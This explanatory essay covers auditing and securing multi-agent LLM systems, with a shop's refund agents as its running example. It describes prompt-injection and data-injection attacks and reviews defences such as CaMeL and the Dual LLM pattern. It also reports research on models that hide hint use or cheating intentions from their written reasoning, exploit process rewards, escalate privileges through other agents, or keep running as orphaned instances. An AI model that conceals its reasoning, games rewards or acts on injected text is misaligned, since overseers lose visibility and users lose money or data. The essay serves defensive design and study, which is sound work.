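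Most organisations seem to be a long way from complete chains. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations said they could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The figure is self-reported, and the reviewers hedge on whether it is representative. They call the resulting problem an attribution gap, in which a call has a valid credential and passes every check, but nobody can connect it to a task that a human authorised. They rate the tokens that carry signed delegation between agents as between a concept and a prototype, with evidence only from within single organisations.

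Even a perfect chain would leave the coat refund in dispute. It would prove that the head of customer service's key signed the standing instruction and that the refund component acted under it, but not that she meant a customer's report of a phone call to count as an agreed exception. Surapani and colleagues call this the intent gap and argue that more cryptography cannot close it. Instead, a human can approve the particular payment, or the builder can formally prove that every action the component can take lies within the instruction. For a shop, the practical choice is to have a person approve late returns and let the other refunds go through without review.

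### Messages as evidence, and a model's account of itself

An auditor could also read the agent's stated reasons. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. These logs are worth keeping, but they may omit factors that affected the agent's actions.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. If the coat refund resembles these questions, the agent in Design A could have paid because of the sentence about Marta but given another reason, such as a damaged seam.

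*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is more encouraging. It distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. Models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was hard enough to require written working. Deciding whether to refund a coat is easy, so an auditor can't count on that difficulty to keep the agent's reasoning visible. Both papers also tested models that have since been surpassed, so the percentages may not apply to the agents a shop would use today.

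The refund component never received the email, so the auditor can use the ticket to check what information the refund component had about the customer's story, whether or not its later explanation was honest. If information could also pass between the two components another way, such as through a shared memory store or folder of files, the auditor has to examine that too. The ticket doesn't show why the mail reader wrote it that way, so for that the auditor still has to rely on the mail reader's input and its own explanation.

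A plan can serve as similar evidence if software enforces it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a pattern in which one component writes the full list of steps before any tool runs, and another carries them out. The paper calls the list an auditable artifact of the agent's intent. That description is fair as long as the executor can do only what is on the list. If the agent is free to ignore the plan, the plan is just another self-report. If the system allows replanning, the auditor needs every version of the plan and the event that led to each change.

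### Supervising the process

The coat refund would look fine by most outcome measures. The customer got her money and didn't complain, and the amount was under the cap. Only someone who examined the steps would find that no staff member had confirmed the exception.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun, then at the research organisation Ought, argue more generally for building systems from steps that humans can understand and check, rather than optimising them end to end for a final result. For many important tasks, such as long-term plans, the result arrives too late to learn from. A system trained on a measurable result may also learn to score well without doing what people wanted. If the shop trained its refund agent to minimise complaints, for example, the agent might learn to pay doubtful claims. Boundaries between components make the process easier to supervise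 because they give the supervisor definite steps to check.

The experimental support comes mostly from mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. Rewarding only correct final answers led to about the same rate of wrong answers and needed fewer human labels. But getting sound reasoning behind the correct answers required feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that imitated it. Sound reasoning of this kind is fairly close to what auditors want, but the results are also an argument that a builder who cares only about accuracy doesn't need feedback on the steps.

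Critics have two serious objections. The first is that step-by-step reward models are hard to make work in practice. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) lists them among its unsuccessful attempts because it was difficult to define a step in general reasoning, to judge whether a step was correct, and to stop the model from exploiting the reward. The second is that pressure on visible steps can teach a model to hide its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning its plan.

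Baker's result is a stronger reason to avoid training on a model's private reasoning than to avoid checking a ticket for the correct amount, since the ticket is part of the work and the checker can compare it with the email. The objection about defining steps is also weaker where the business already has them, as with refunds, whose steps accountants understood long before language models. Open-ended research mostly has no such steps, and a builder who imposes them may end up supervising a process that doesn't match how the work is actually done.

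### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act legally requires some of this record-keeping, but only for high-risk AI systems. Under the current text of *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and helping its users monitor its operation. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification.

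The design duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system under their own authority, also have a six-month minimum. A company that builds such a system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

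These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. For high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A high-risk system on the market or in service before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. However, if the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

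The refund service is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists areas in Annex III including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, and refunds for coats fall under none of these. Help Net Security tells agent developers that their agent is probably high-risk, but that is true only of agents that do the listed kinds of work. The refund service could become high-risk if the shop also used a customer's refund history to decide whether she could buy on credit.

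Splitting a system into components doesn't release its owner from the duty. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, according to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The draft applies the same principle to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A lender could not divide a credit decision among five agents and argue that none of them makes it.

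Article 12 requires less than the auditor of the coat refund would want. Bengio and colleagues describe regulators as converging on tamper-evident records, but Article 12 does not require them, as Help Net Security acknowledges. Even an ordinary log can have value as evidence if a matching entry at the payment provider supports it, so Help Net Security goes too far in arguing that a log someone could silently alter has none. A careful AI provider would still want tamper-evident records. Two technical standards that might settle such details, prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC DIS 24970, were unfinished in April 2026. Article 12 also does not mention delegation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that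 nobody exercised.

### Where good records fall short

A complete log can be too long to use. If the shop handles 500 refunds a day and each produces a dozen entries, the auditor has about 180,000 entries a month to review. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full histories for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But the overpaid lamp and the coat were small, routine refunds, and so is each payment in a set that adds up to an unauthorised total, so the shop would have kept only summaries of the cases it later needed to examine. It could instead keep every entry for six months, read a random sample, and use ordinary code to search the rest for patterns such as repeated refunds to one customer.

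Logs are also a privacy risk. The coat entry includes a customer's email, a staff member's name and perhaps a payment identifier, and an attacker who obtains the log gets these details for every customer. Append-only storage also makes it awkward to delete a customer's data when the law requires it. One workaround is to encrypt the personal content with a separate key per customer and put only the encrypted text in the permanent log. Destroying a customer's key makes that content unreadable but leaves the chain intact. An auditor can then confirm that the mail reader received something but can't find out what it was.

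Free text causes disputes that more logging can't resolve, because the log only preserves the ambiguous sentence. Three careful readers might disagree about whether "Exception agreed by Marta" is a confirmed fact, a customer's claim or the mail reader's guess. To prevent this, before any dispute arises, the builder has to give the sender separate fields for what the customer claims and what the shop has confirmed.

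Dividing a system into components can also spread responsibility until nobody seems to hold any. The mail reader summarised an email, the order lookup returned a correct order, and the refund component applied an instruction that allows exceptions. Each component's record is defensible, but the shop still lost 90 euros. The components can't be answerable for this, because only people and organisations can pay compensation or lose a job. In Design B, nobody decided whether a ticket could count as proof of an exception, and that decision belonged to whoever designed the ticket. Bengio and colleagues make whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent. In Design B, that layer is the ordinary code that passes the tickets along. The shop should name a person responsible for each component, and also for that code and the ticket format.

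## Giving each component only the permissions it needs

The shop can use good records to discover afterwards that it paid a refund nobody had approved, but permissions limit how much it can lose. Permissions matter most when a component takes input from someone who wants to misuse it, which can happen in a refund service that anyone can email.

### Least privilege and privilege separation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles, including least privilege. Zhang, Su and colleagues apply several of these principles to agents in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025). They say least privilege also means giving up any extra permission as soon as the action that required it is over. They propose starting a new agent for each task, giving it only the data that task needs, and discarding it afterwards.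 The shop would therefore use a new mail reader for every email, so that a hostile message couldn't affect how the component reads the next one.

Complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, requires a check on every access. If the refund component logs in at nine and pays refunds until five, the payment system has to check each refund, not just the login. A further principle, separation of privilege, requires two keys for one action, so that a single mistake, deception or theft isn't enough to trigger it. The shop would follow this principle if it required a staff member to approve every refund above 100 euros.

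Privilege separation sounds almost the same but means splitting one program into parts with different rights. The best-known example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how it was split. An OpenSSH server needs full control of its machine because it must be able to start a session as any user. It also has to process data from people who haven't logged in yet. When one process did both jobs, a bug in the code that handled this data could give an attacker control of the whole machine. The divided version runs that code in a process with almost no rights. A second, smaller process keeps the rights and accepts only a short list of requests, such as checking a password. An attacker who takes over the first process can still make those requests, but can't do much else.

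Design B follows the same plan, with the mail reader as the untrusted part and the ticket as the request. The trusted part of OpenSSH is ordinary code, but in agent systems a language model often becomes part of the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) objects that a model follows a rule only with some probability. If a model refuses 99% of malicious requests and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a good reason to put ordinary code between any model and the payment system.

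### What a hostile email can reach

A component's exposure is the set of actions that someone could cause by controlling its input. It includes every action the component's credentials allow and every action other components would take in response to a message it can send. A single agent sends no messages to other components, so its exposure is everything its tools can do.

In Design A, a hostile email can therefore exploit all four of the agent's permissions: reading mail, reading orders, paying refunds and sending replies. These permissions are more dangerous together than separately. Looking up an order or sending a reply is harmless by itself, but an agent that can do both could look up another customer's order and send that customer's home address to the attacker.

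The mail reader in Design B can only write a ticket, so the risk it poses depends on what a ticket can contain. Suppose the shop replaces the risky free-text reason field with a code from a fixed list, such as "damaged", "missing" or "wrong item". The mail reader can then output only an order number, a reason code and an amount, and ordinary code rejects a ticket that contains anything else. These fields have no room for an instruction, but a hostile email can still determine all three values.

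The order number is the most dangerous of these values because the attacker can name somebody else's order, so ordinary code must check that the order belongs to the sender. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) discuss the same risk for a furniture shop's chatbot, which a user might trick into returning another customer's order. They suggest asking users for their credentials before such an action, or blocking access to other people's data for the whole session.

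The sender's identity has to reach this check without passing through the mail reader, since anyone who can use an email to falsify the order number could falsify the sender's name too. The "From" line isn't proof either, because anyone can forge it. The safest option is to have the customer confirm the request from her account.

| Ticket field | What a hostile email can do | What ordinary code checks | What the attacker can still do |
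|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Name another customer's order | The order belongs to the confirmed sender | Name one of her own orders |
| Reason code | Report damage that never happened | The code is on the list and fits the return rules | Give a false reason that fits the rules |
| Amount | Claim more than the customer paid | The amount is at most 100 euros and at most the price, less earlier refunds | Claim the full price for partial damage |

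The last column is roughly what a dishonest customer could do with an ordinary web form. Shops dealt with such fraud long before language models, for example by asking for a photograph or waiting for the returned item. The shop also needs a running total of each customer's refunds, to catch cases like the three 90-euro refunds. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such totals among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

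The shop has to repeat the calculation for every component that might receive text written by a stranger. The refund component never receives the email, but an order record may include a delivery note the customer typed at checkout. If the order lookup returns the whole record, an instruction in that note reaches the refund component, which can pay out money. The lookup should return only the fields needed for the refund decision, such as the owner, date, items and price.

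Most of these checks would also protect the payment tool in Design A, but they wouldn't stop that design's agent from putting one customer's order into a reply to another customer. Preventing that would require checks on the order and reply tools too.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule for builders. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably guarantee this, so their six design patterns give up some generality in return for security.

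The most restrictive of these is the action selector. The model reads a request and picks from a fixed list of actions, such as "show my last order" or "start a return". Ordinary code carries out the action, and the result never goes back to the model. Text stored in an order therefore can't influence what the agent does next. The customer's own message can still influence the choice, so every action on the list has to be safe for that customer to take. The service rejects requests its designers didn't foresee, and writing the list becomes most of the work.

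If the shop wants to know how many of last month's 400 complaints concern a particular lamp, it can use the map-reduce pattern. A separate model call with no tools reads each email and returns only "yes" or "no". Ordinary code rejects any other answer and counts the results. A malicious email can change the answer for that email but not for the other 399. This guarantee would no longer hold if each call returned a free-text summary and another model read all the summaries.

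Context minimisation removes text from a model's context once it is no longer needed. For example, a model turns the customer's question into a database query, and the harness then deletes the question before a model writes the reply. The question can affect which query runs, but any instructions in it about how to word the reply don't reach the model writing it. The reply writer in Design B already works this way if it receives the ticket and the refund result but not the email.

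### Plans, steps and roles

Many tasks need several actions in a row, and the right sequence depends on the request. The enforced plan that auditors use as evidence can also limit the agent's actions, provided that a model writes it before reading any untrusted data. Builders call this pattern plan-then-execute. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email but can't change the recipient or add another action.

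Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. It protects well against unusual actions but does little when a routine action is dangerous. It relies on the request being honest, the planner being able to choose the actions in advance, and the planned actions being safe with any data an attacker might supply. The last condition doesn't hold in the refund service, where the plan for every refund is to read the email, look up the order, pay and reply. Because the plan already includes a payment, a hostile email only needs to change the order number or the amount.

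Del Rosario and colleagues combine the pattern with limits on which tools each component can use. The planner only writes the plan, so it may need no tools. Each step of the plan names one tool, and the executor starts a temporary agent that has only this tool, so an agent reading the email can't use the payment tool. CrewAI, a software framework for building multi-agent systems, lets developers list the tools allowed for each task, and this list overrides the agent's own. If the developer leaves the list undefined, even by mistake, the task inherits every tool the agent has.

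Role-based access control adds a permanent upper limit on each component's permissions. An administrator assigns permissions to a role, such as "order reader", and each component receives the permissions of its role. A component can use a tool only if both its role and the current step allow it. If the planner mistakenly includes a payment in a step for an order reader, the system blocks the payment. When Del Rosario and colleagues wrote in 2025, CrewAI and similar frameworks did not yet implement these roles.

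In their proposal, the planner also assigns each agent's role. This weakens the protection, because a planner that puts a payment in the wrong step could also give that step the wrong role. The shop can avoid this by fixing each component's role in its configuration, where no model can change it. For high-risk work, Del Rosario and colleagues also want an expert to approve the plan before anything runs, but they warn that even experts may approve a model's plan that looks sensible and is wrong.

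### The two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a way to work with untrusted text without showing it to the model that chooses the actions. The design divides an assistant into two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can ask the controller to run tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and passes data between the other parts.

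Suppose a member of staff asks such an assistant to handle the latest refund email. The privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch it. The controller stores the text in a variable named EMAIL and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests the order number from EMAIL. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores its output in another variable, ORDER. When the privileged model requests a lookup of ORDER, the controller inserts the actual number during the call, so the privileged model directs the whole job without seeing anything the customer wrote.

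Willison allows one exception, which is when the quarantined model sorts a text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories before showing it to the privileged model. The reason code in Design B works this way, which is why it can't be free text.

The pattern guarantees that text in the email never reaches the privileged model, which can trigger tool calls. The protection depends on the user's request being trustworthy, which fails if the user pastes in a stranger's text. It also depends on the controller never leaking the content of a variable to the privileged model. A new feature that showed that model a summary of the content would undo the protection. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes the software more complicated and the assistant less pleasant to use.

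The design also has a gap that Willison did not see at first. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed it out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the paper that introduced the CaMeL system. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and a malicious line in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then carries out its plan unchanged, but the document goes to the attacker. The false order number in the refund service is an example of the same problem.

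### CaMeL

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. For a refund, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_refund_email()
claim = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order number and amount", email)
order = look_up_order(claim.order_number)
if claim.amount > 100:
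    ask_staff(order, claim.amount)
else:
    issue_refund(order, claim.amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of tag. Sources record where a value came from, and readers list who may see it. A value derived from another inherits its tags. The email comes from a stranger, so the order number and amount that the quarantined model extracts from it also count as untrusted.

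Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the values passed to it and their tags, then returns "allow" or "deny". One of CaMeL's policies lets an assistant change a password only if the new password came from the user. The shop could write a policy that accepts an untrusted order number only if the order belongs to the confirmed sender, and otherwise asks a member of staff. If an order's only permitted readers are the shop and the customer who placed it, a policy on replies can block its details from being sent to anyone else, which helps prevent the address leak.

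These two mechanisms support different guarantees. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity for agents as the requirement that every tool call stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. CaMeL meets this requirement because the privileged model writes the program before any email comes in. A customer can still influence which branch runs, for instance by claiming 99 euros to avoid the staff check, but she can't add a new branch. What she can do with the data depends entirely on the policies, so a shop that writes none has no protection against a false order number.

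The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the program, the tools and the interpreter. The privileged model writes code to handle data it hasn't seen, so it needs information in advance about what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this to the tool descriptions in their tests before CaMeL became reasonably useful. The tools must also correspond to meaningful actions, as Christodorescu and colleagues note. Developers can write a sensible policy for "issue a refund", but not for "click at this point on the screen".

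The interpreter has to track every way in which untrusted data affects a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of information flow in agents, gives an example that CaMeL's interpreter misses. Suppose a program changes a value only if the email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the unchanged value still depends on the email, but CaMeL doesn't mark it as untrusted because the line that would have changed it never ran. The paper concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system, offers a sound guarantee for arbitrary programs that agents write.

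CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting an order number is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the shop's own machines. The provider of the larger planning model would then never receive the customers' emails.

### Results on AgentDojo

The standard test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. In the attacked versions, some of the data the agent reads contains hidden instructions. Researchers measure how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent still completes.

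Independent tests in 2026 confirm CaMeL's security on this benchmark but also show that it leaves many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw completed 59 tasks and let four attacks through. Its developers had an interest in the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to run it, so the results may somewhat favour their system.

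Nikolaou and colleagues got a better result using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks when there were no attacks. In 22 others, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model would probably reduce these failures. In another 17, the security rules blocked a harmless request, which is more worrying. The variant that Nikolaou and colleagues were testing completed the remaining nine, but CaMeL failed them, mostly because it also checks who may read a piece of data.

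For comparison, the unprotected agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran on AgentDojo completed 71.0% of tasks on average, from 22.7% for the weakest of five models to 88.7% for the strongest. Subtracting 49 or 29 tasks from this average would be misleading because the models and set-ups differ. AssetOpsBench, another benchmark, allows a like-for-like comparison. In it, an orchestrator hands professional tasks to four specialised subagents. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across the same five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, which is a smaller drop but still a large one.

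To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among subagents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
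| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that drop comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite resisted most attacks without CaMeL, but it also failed at most ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. No attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5.5, but that doesn't show it is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to large-scale tests in which attackers adapted their methods to the target and had some success against every leading model. The few attacks that got past CaMeL used messages between agents, and an extended version that also controls these messages stopped them all.

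These tests ran without any data-flow policies, so they show only that CaMeL stops strangers from adding actions. CaMeL is less effective when an attacker corrupts the data rather than the instructions, as with the false order number. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 23.1% against CaMeL with its normal policies. The same undefended agent followed only 0.2% of injected instructions. For a refund service with a recent model, the main danger may therefore be false data, and how well CaMeL protects against it depends on the shop's rules.

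AgentDojo may also make defences look more effective than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks in changing environments, using GPT-4o as the base agent. Most defended agents still completed over half of their AgentDojo tasks under attack, but on the new tasks all the defences built on GPT-4o did much worse than the unprotected agent. A system like CaMeL that writes its whole plan in advance would probably do especially badly on such tasks, because the right next step depends on what the agent has just read.

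*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The extended system used about 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Misleading content on the screen, such as a fake cookie banner, could still deceive it, because the false information came in as data.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time. The shop might also need a rule about order, such as requiring staff approval before any refund on a late return. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds such rules to CaMeL. It converts the program into a map of every point in the plan and every step that could follow. Standard verification software then checks each possible path before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends it to the planner, which tries to repair the program.

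Nikolaou and colleagues tried this on a plan for a security team that investigates alerts and isolates infected computers. They wrote seven faulty versions, such as one that isolates a computer without approval and one that opens an incident ticket and never closes it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed the faults to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the score is weak evidence of how often such faults occur in practice.

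Checking a plan in advance avoids running one that would fail at the last step, but it can't replace the checks at run time. CaMeLoT fully covered 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that its developers tried to copy. Most of the rest depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a file at that moment. CaMeLoT also examines one plan at a time, so the shop still needs its running total.

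### Who writes the rules

All these designs depend on somebody writing down what each component may do. Willison, who otherwise welcomes CaMeL, is nervous about this. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still struggles with the permission settings of Amazon's cloud. A system can ask a person to approve doubtful actions, but people who see many such requests soon approve them all.

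A general-purpose agent needs different permissions for each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers manage their code. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. A person or a program has to work out these permissions from the wording of the request, possibly when the agent's context already contains text from strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

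The shop can set permissions more easily because its components are narrow. It knows before the first email arrives that the mail reader will never need to pay anyone and that the order lookup will never need to change an order, so it can write their permissions once and review them when the job changes. Perhaps the best security argument for dividing an agent is that a person can write the policy for a component with one fixed job on half a page, which isn't possible for a component that might be asked to do anything.

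The shop still has to choose its limits carefully. Suppose 50 of its 500 daily refunds exceed 100 euros and go to a member of staff. Spending two minutes on each would take her an hour and 40 minutes a day, but if she spends only five seconds, her approval is worth very little. Raising the limit to 150 euros might leave her ten refunds that she can examine properly. If the shop also allows each customer only three automatic refunds a month, the higher limit would raise the most that one dishonest customer could take without human review from 300 to 450 euros a month. The shop can compare this figure with what it pays for her time.

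## How permission limits fail when components exchange messages

The shop now limits what each component can do with its own credentials. But the mail reader can still cause a payment it has no permission to make, because the refund component acts on the mail reader's tickets. Reviewing each component's permissions separately will miss this.

Permission limits can fail in three ways. A component may use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, it may give a subagent more authority than the job needs, or several permitted steps may add up to something nobody approved.

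### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose the file where it wrote debugging output. One user chose the file that held the billing records, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

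*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the same failure for agents. It occurs when a user isn't permitted to access a resource but the agent is, and the agent acts with its own permission instead of the user's. For example, an employee might ask for everybody's salaries from an agent that can read the personnel database for administrative work.

The order lookup's credential covers every order, so a ticket with somebody else's order number would make the lookup a confused deputy, a component that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The shop prevents this by checking that the order belongs to the confirmed sender, which tests the customer's permission rather than the component's.

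Language models are especially prone to this mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends them an instruction. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this in a simulated home in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. A search agent that the user had installed from an outside source had no access to the front door, but it asked the other agents to unlock the door, and the agent in charge of the lock did so. A trustworthy search agent could pass on the same request after reading a malicious text. Ji and colleagues reproduced the attack on two other multi-agent systems, but these proofs of concept don't show how often it would work.

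Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three popular software packages for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has. By default, none checks whether a particular call is allowed with the amount and recipient the model has filled in, which leaves that check to the developer.

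Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that checks each call against lists and limits the model can't change, and refuses any call they don't cover. In tests, it refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacker that adapted to its refusals. An earlier version allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that never counts as greater than the limit. These results come from the developer's tests of his own tool, but the bug is a useful warning to anyone writing a similar check.

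### Delegation that passes on too much

Suppose the shop adds an orchestrator for complicated returns, with permission to read orders and pay refunds of up to 100 euros. The orchestrator starts a subagent to find a delivery date on the courier's website. If the subagent gets a copy of the orchestrator's credential, a malicious sentence on the website could cause it to pay a refund, although its job was only to find a date.

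An orchestrator can delegate more authority than the user's request calls for without anyone deciding that it should. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an orchestrator to summarise some invoices. One of the messages it reads contains a request for payment. The orchestrator passes that request to a finance subagent that has a credential for making payments, but doesn't mention that the user's request was only to read.

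The countermeasure is a rule that authority can never grow at a handover. If A₀ is the set of actions the user authorised, A₁ the orchestrator's and A₂ the subagent's, then A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) enforce this rule with a broker, which is ordinary code between the agents and their tools. When the orchestrator delegates a job, the broker issues a new token that lists a narrower set of actions, works only for the receiving subagent and soon expires. The courier subagent's token might allow it to read one tracking page for five minutes. The broker checks the token at every tool call, and editing the list invalidates the token's signature.

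Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent with a copy of the full credential could carry out all 8,100, while one with a narrowed token could carry out 1.5 on average. This difference is almost guaranteed by the design, since the token lists only what the subtask needs, but it illustrates that the damage a subagent can do depends on its task and doesn't grow as the company adds tools. Each permission check took about 2.6 microseconds. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on these principles.

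Narrowing permissions does not stop every attack. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed that an attacker who can impersonate the subagent can use its token. A hijacked orchestrator can still delegate every permission it holds. The refund component will still issue a refund for a false ticket if its token allows any refund up to 100 euros. To prevent that, the token would have to specify the order and the amount, and both would have to come from something other than the mail reader.

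Permissions can also outlast the task they were granted for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes orphaned instances, agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent that started them. If the shop suspends its orchestrator after a suspicious refund, it must also cancel every token derived from the orchestrator's token. The shop may also withdraw a permission halfway through a long task, which is another reason to check every access.

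### Permitted steps that nobody approved together

The three 90-euro refunds involve neither of these mistakes. Suppose a customer buys three chairs at 90 euros each and sends a separate email about each one. A single refund of 270 euros would go to a member of staff, but ScopeGate would allow three refunds of 90 euros because its cap applies to each call separately.

The shop can have its payment code add up each customer's refunds over the past 30 days and require staff approval for any refund that would take the total above 100 euros. The first 90-euro refund would go through automatically, but the second would need approval because it would bring the total to 180 euros. A limit of three automatic refunds a month would be looser, allowing all 270 euros through.

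The code has to reserve the amount before it issues the refund. If the three requests arrive together, each check might read a total of zero before the others have recorded anything, and all three would pass. The shop also has to decide which accounts count as one customer. Three accounts that send refunds to the same bank card should probably share a total.

Information can add up in the same way. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is allowed to read a calendar, location data, emails and contacts, and can combine them to infer a relationship that none of them discloses. This is harder to limit than refunds because there is no obvious unit for measuring what an agent has inferred.

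A component can also have power over an action it can't take. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls this gatekeeping. Suppose the shop adds a component that marks customers as reliable, and reliable customers can receive large refunds without staff approval. The component has no access to payments, so a permission review would probably rate it harmless, even though it determines which large refunds staff never check.

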